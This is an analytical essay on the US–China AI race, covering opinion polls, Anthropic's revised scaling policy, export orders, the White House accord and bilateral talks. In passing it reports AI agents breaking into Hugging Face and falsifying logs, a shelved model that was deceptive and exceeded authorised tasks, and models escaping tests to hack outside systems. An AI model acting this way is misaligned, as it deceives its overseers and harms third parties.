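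Respondents then rated two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated.

Only the article with Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to GovAI. The article about staying ahead of China did little. The comparison group had also just read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment could not measure the effect of hearing about a race for the first time, and nationalist arguments may be more persuasive than the result suggests. The experiment also measured people's opinions within minutes of their reading one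 article. A slogan that a president repeats for months could have more influence, or people could get used to it.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger effect with a less careful method. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or policies that allowed it, raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for rapid development rose from 19 to 33 per cent, while support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent but remained higher. Everyone answered both times, so some people may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollster was suggesting.

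### What Americans answer when speed has a price

Polls seem to disagree about whether Americans want to race, mostly because some ask only about winning while others mention a cost.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people from spring 2025. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults, and the Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) put its questions about China to about half of its 1,254 respondents. All three surveys asked about the U.S. leading, or about China leading, without mentioning trade-offs.

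Other pollsters made people choose. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers 1,001 registered voters, and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* covers 2,702 voters surveyed by the company Change Research.

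| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is it that the US be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
| Ronald Reagan Institute, May–June 2026 | How concerned are you about China developing more advanced AI than the US? | Concerned 75%, not concerned 24% |
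| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, go fast 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China? | Careful 8 in 10, rapid 2 in 10 |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the lead might pass to China? | A majority for stricter rules |

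In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent of people said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. Most of those who wanted the lead must therefore also have wanted the rules. Support for the rules wasn't limited to the president's opponents, since 79 per cent of Republicans favoured them. Given these answers, RAND went too far in taking its result as "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win.

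The questions that include a trade-off have their own bias. "Careful" is an attractive word, and few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose managing risks. These questions also did not specify how large the loss would be, and someone who accepts falling three months behind China might not accept five years. The Change Research question is the most convincing because it includes losing the lead to China as a possible result.

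Concern about Chinese AI may also be partly concern about China in general. The Reagan Institute asked about 11 Chinese activities, from spying to buying American land, and between 71 and 82 per cent of people were concerned about each. AI was in the middle, at 75 per cent. In the same survey, 48 per cent supported and 44 per cent opposed a trade deal that would make it easier to sell China advanced technology with possible military uses, in return for rare earths and purchases of farm products. Many people who worry about Chinese technology would evidently still accept such a deal.

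In autumn 2026, after months of public argument about slowing AI development, Americans still favoured caution by a wide margin. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

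In polls, American voters support AI safeguards more strongly than international coordination on AI. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which 80 per cent of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Only 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, while 49 per cent preferred that it act independently. In the New Majority poll, 74 per cent did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. An American president could probably win voters' support for domestic safety rules more easily than for a treaty with Beijing.

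### Who people think is ahead

Two polls published within weeks of each other in mid-2026 had almost opposite results on which country Americans think is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 per cent said the United States was. In a poll by the British firm Public First, 51 per cent of Americans said the United States was ahead and 24 per cent said China was, according to Futurism.

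The results differ partly because the polls offered different answers. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) let people say the two countries were "about equally advanced", which 18 per cent did, and another 33 per cent were not sure. Public First's figures for the two countries and "don't know" add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for a tie. But among people who picked a country, China led by three to one in Pew's poll and trailed by two to one in Public First's, and a missing option hardly explains that reversal. Many Americans probably have no firm view, so small differences in wording or sampling can change their answers a lot.

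*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, Politico, 2026) reports on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in 11 of the countries, including Britain, France and Canada, saw China as the leader in AI. In Germany only 23 per cent put the United States first. Tests of released models show that the United States leads. Like the belief in a missile gap, this mistake could matter if politicians shared it or found it useful. So far it has not led the American public to favour faster AI development.

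### Opinion in China

Surveys offer much less evidence about what Chinese people think of an AI race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. The question doesn't mention drawbacks of regulation or competing countries, so it measures support for safeguards in general more than support for slowing AI development in one's own country.

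In a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, 43 per cent disagreed with pausing the development of large AI systems and 35 per cent agreed. *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI* compares this result with American polls on the pause, which technology leaders had proposed in an open letter. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent of Americans in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities estimated 51 per cent when it described the signatories as "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, though the two polls may have differed in other ways too. Elite students also differ from a cross-section of adults in age and education, which could explain as much of the gap between the countries as nationality does.

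General surveys suggest that the Chinese public sees the United States as a rival but disagrees about how to respond. OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025) reports that only 17 per cent of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend, and that opinion was split on China's proper role in the world. The survey was not about AI. Respondents may also be guarded with pollsters, and public opinion has less direct influence on policy in Beijing than in Washington.

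### AI researchers and officials

According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the largest recent survey of AI researchers found that they gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A comparison of American voters with AI experts found that both groups favoured regulation, but that voters thought large-scale harm to society was more likely and would be worse than the experts did. Neither result shows whether experts think their country should race to lead in AI. A researcher who sees a serious risk of disaster might want everybody to slow down, or might want the most careful developer to finish first.

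In 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers from nearly a dozen companies signed a petition asking the United States to support international tools for pacing AI development, according to eMarketer's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. This shows that many people inside the companies want a way to slow down together, but not what share of AI workers agree, because a petition doesn't record who read it and refused to sign.

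Surveys of the officials who would make the decision are rarer still. Before the 2025 study of local officials, its researchers knew of only one survey of American policymakers' views on AI. That earlier survey covered 690 people in local government and dealt mainly with uses such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery. Local officials' views on those uses are not much help in predicting what a president would do after hearing that China was about to build superintelligence.

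## What governments and companies did under pressure to compete

Real decisions are better evidence about racing than poll answers or moves in a game, because the people who make them have to live with the results. But a president or an executive can blame a rival for something they wanted to do anyway. It therefore helps to ask whether the decision-maker named a rival, whether the decision changed the speed of AI development or the safeguards around it, and whether competition at home, lobbying or ideology would explain it just as well.

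### Biden's order and the one Trump dropped

Hours after taking office on 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about large training runs and share their safety test results. The repeal removed a safeguard by ending officials' right to that information. It probably did little to speed up AI development, since the order had not stopped anyone from training or releasing a model.

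Domestic politics can explain the repeal without any fear of China. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders in the same document, and the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to scrap this one as a left-wing obstacle to innovation. Six months after the repeal, the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) tied it to American leadership. That order of events fits Edelman's view that the race is used to justify decisions after the fact.

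In May 2026 Trump cited the United States' lead over China when he postponed signing an order on AI testing. The order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release. He was due to sign it on 21 May, and executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he put it off. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that.

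*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the lobbying behind this. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, each telephoned Trump that day. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the scheme. Musk and Zuckerberg compete with those two companies, so they may have had commercial reasons to resist it that were unrelated to China. Trump was not obviously chasing votes, since a poll of Republican voters published the next day found 79 per cent in favour of government testing before release, though the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had commissioned it.

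Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a milder order with a limit of 30 days instead of 90. The rivalry with China was the same in June as in May, so it can't explain by itself why he rejected one version and accepted the other. The lobbyists seem to have got the test shortened but not removed.

Trump cited China when he declined Amodei's call to slow down in September, but no order to do so was pending. In Congress, Speaker Johnson wanted to summon industry leaders to "one big meeting", while Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow the pace, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Neither proposed a specific rule. The argument about China may have helped to prevent a proposal, but there was none for it to defeat. Trump had also dismissed the warnings themselves, and a president who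 does not believe in the danger has no reason to slow down, with or without competition from China.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's decision on 24 February 2026 to drop a safety promise from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safeguard and giving competition as the reason. The policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This meant it would have to pause if a model was about to become too dangerous for the existing safeguards.

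Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped its commitment to pause because it expected that caution might make it lose the race, not because this had already happened.

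Some of the company's other reasons would apply even without competitors. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the strictest safeguards were also beyond any single company. RAND has said that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is currently impossible to meet.

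Anthropic's representatives put more weight on rivals when speaking to the press. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. These competitors are other AI developers in general, not China in particular.

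The change affected future safeguards more than existing ones. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept all the protections it already had. But it moved stronger ones, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. This is awkward for anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead, because theft is one of the quickest ways for a follower to catch up.

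The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent precautions. Williams and Freund think the main difference is the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if others fell short, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. In return, it promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

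Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also note that Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit talks itself into one small concession after another. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the company is giving up on hard commitments, but prefers that it do so openly rather than silently.

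Williams and Freund ended up more positive about the new policy than they began, for a similar reason. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A company that has promised to pause when its model reaches a threshold has a motive to decide that the model hasn't reached it, so the promise could have made the company's risk assessments less honest. This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also means the old one could not have done what the public thought it would.

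Pressure from the American government is a competing explanation. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that February over military uses of its models, and Engadget connected the dispute to the policy change. The connection is plausible but weak, because the promise to pause concerned when Anthropic would train and release models, while the Pentagon's complaint was about how soldiers could use them. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July, and may change it again.

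### Executives who would slow down if everyone did

A month before Anthropic changed its policy, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that they would prefer a pause, or at least a slower pace, if everyone joined in. Semafor reported that both doubted a single company could slow down without help from regulators.

If the executives meant what they said, their companies are in something like the coordination game in RAND's first model, where each is content to hold back as long as the others do. But while the condition remains unmet, an executive can sound responsible by making the statement and the company can carry on at full speed. Anthropic has gone slightly further by putting a version of the offer in writing. Its new policy commits it to following the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant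 developers are doing so. That would be a serious promise if anybody could establish what the others were doing, and the policy lets Anthropic judge when it is confident enough.

### The order to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Rivalry can also lead a government to restrict access to a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The only quick way to comply was to switch both models off for all customers. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

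The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent legal process, and it warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new frontier models.

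Officials did not name China in public, but MacCarthy (2026) thinks part of the reason was a suspicion that people in China could use American models to attack American infrastructure (*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Axios reported that the government was also alarmed by a report from Amazon, which Trump described as both a competitor and a part-owner of Anthropic. Anthropic's continuing dispute with the Pentagon was another influence. In an interview a week later, Trump said he might have seen Anthropic as a national security threat the week before, but no longer did. He said he did not want to shut the company down because the United States was beating China "by a lot".

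The controls lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The controls cut off customers but did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, so a government could have issued them because it badly wanted to win a race.

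It may also have harmed the American plan to sell models to friendly countries. MacCarthy argues that foreign buyers have learned that American models can become unavailable overnight, which makes it harder to persuade them to give up Chinese ones. He adds that Beijing is restricting models too. It has told Chinese users to remove Anthropic's models and is moving towards requiring that China's most capable models be closed, with access only for approved users. If Chinese companies stop publishing the weights of their best models, fear of American attacks could be a reason, alongside profit or secrecy. This is a security dilemma, in which each government restricts models partly because it expects the other to use them as weapons.

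### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

OpenAI did this while competing hard with Anthropic and Google, so competition does not always force a company to release whatever it has. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since few businesses want an agent that misleads them. This is partly an example of the everyday reliability that competition tends to encourage. OpenAI was also under scrutiny. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face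 during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers faced only a short delay. Shelving a release did not require the company to slow its research.

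### The White House accord

On the day of the Times report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

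1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
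4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Hindustan Times, praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures could become law. Basu reports that Amodei called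 the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord sets no limit on speed, as Gan's model assumes. Amodei had asked for a slower pace 17 days earlier, but the accord provides for voluntary audits instead. Trump's wish to stay ahead of China probably explains part of that difference, as does his general dislike of regulation, which he had shown by the first day of his term. The companies had their own reasons to sign, since voluntary audits are less burdensome than a law.

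### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Both governments included the agreement in their written summaries of the meeting, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* reported. The promise addresses the danger that a state fearing a surprise attack might automate its response. It also required little sacrifice, because few leaders want to hand over that decision. Xi attacked American export controls at the same meeting, while Biden's advisers were urging Trump's incoming team to keep them.

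Trump has met Xi three times in 2026, and the written record is uneven:

| Meeting | What the leaders or their officials reported | What the governments wrote down |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Discussion of AI, followed by agreement to set up a dialogue | Nothing on AI in the American fact sheet |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Both items, in both governments' statements |
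| Shenzhen, November | People must be involved in military decisions made with AI | A general Chinese line on human control, with nothing on military limits |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths and the reopening of Chinese markets to American beef. It does not mention that the two presidents also talked about AI.

In September the US and Chinese governments issued nearly identical statements that gave different names to their new dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, which call it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American statement and an "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's new term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China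 AI hotline*, but kept using its own. Since the two governments left the summit with different accounts of what to call the technology, they could easily disagree later about a promise to limit it.

Neither government defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. VOA interviewed specialists including Paul Triolo, who thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country, and Kyle Chan, who gave the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold and appoint technical staff.

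The channel would be most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and disables a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick call from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating, but Washington would make the same call if it had attacked the hospital deliberately. To be believed, it would have to share evidence that is harder to fake, such as the company's logs, which could reveal how the model works. Triolo therefore expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

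The day after the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry reported only that the countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's Czech-language article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The difference is large because an operation can include thousands of strikes.

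Bessent insisted that none of this affected the race. He called Chinese models dangerous and wanted American laboratories to stay at the frontier as the best defence against them, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump told Fox News after the trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Three days before the meeting the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules, and in September the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. The two governments were therefore able to agree on certain limits without giving up anything either thought would help it win.

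### Safety without trust

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks this is roughly the right ambition for now. He thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible at present, and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because it believes doing so protects its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would aim to make both countries better at safety and to let each see what the other is doing.

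American and Chinese specialists would share warnings about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build a stronger system, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle is clear enough to rule out some exchanges and allow others. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

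Sheehan argues that if each side hears nothing about the other's precautions, it will assume there are none and feel more pressure to hurry. A few hours of technical conversation often make it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a danger, even though a Chinese official who says his government takes it seriously may be lying. That gives the Americans some confidence in China's understanding of the problem, though not in its intentions. Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for promises of safety, because he expects that a government taking precautions only as a concession would carry them out badly.

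Sheehan's plan works best for precautions that a country would want anyway, such as keeping AI models from attacking its own hospitals. It works less well where safety means giving up a lead, because only the country that delays loses ground, while its rival shares the benefit. Sheehan accepts that the plan may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous. Anything more ambitious would require the two governments to check on each other.

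Promises about released models are the easiest to check, because anyone can test the models. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set standards for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and that approved auditors certify models from every country. The United States could then require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to host only certified models. This would cover Chinese open-weight models without inspections in China, but it would not apply to models that a company or an army keeps to itself.

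A limit on training is harder to check, since inspectors would have to know where large groups of chips are and what they are being used for. Governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most closely guarded buildings, and in the models of a pause, inspectors would also have to find a cheater before it caught up. Human control of weapons may be the hardest to check. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove the requirement with a software update on the first day of a war. Even in an army that kept the requirement, an officer might approve every target within seconds because the machine is usually right. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the Shenzhen understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

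### Why these decisions do not add up to a rate

No government or company in these cases agreed to train its models more slowly. When they showed restraint, they limited who could use a model or delayed its release to customers, usually after a specific scare such as a jailbreak, a failed test or a run of hacking incidents. Neither side gave up much in the agreements with China. Decision-makers therefore appear to consider fewer options under pressure to compete, and to choose among them in response to more immediate events.

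Governments and companies also gave China as a reason less often than American speeches suggest. Trump named it in May and September, but the companies mostly cited competition with one another. An agreement with Beijing would not have removed the pressure that Anthropic described, and common rules for American companies would have removed only some of it.

The roughly even split between restraint and haste in these cases is not good evidence that the two are equally common, because some decisions are more likely to become public than others. Suppose a rival gives companies a reason to cut a precaution in 100 decisions, and they cut it in 90. If reporters hear about five of those 90 and five of the ten in which the company kept the precaution, the public record will show an even split. Companies like to announce their caution and can easily keep quiet about a test that ended two weeks early.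 The bias can also run the other way, since employees may leak a scandal and never mention an uneventful delay.

Nearly all the evidence is also American, and most of it comes from two years under one president. Chinese companies may have delayed or rushed just as many models without outsiders hearing of it. To estimate how often decision-makers give in to race pressure, researchers would need a record of all decisions, not just the famous ones. For each model, it could include how long the developer planned to test it, how long the testing lasted, and whether a rival released something in between.
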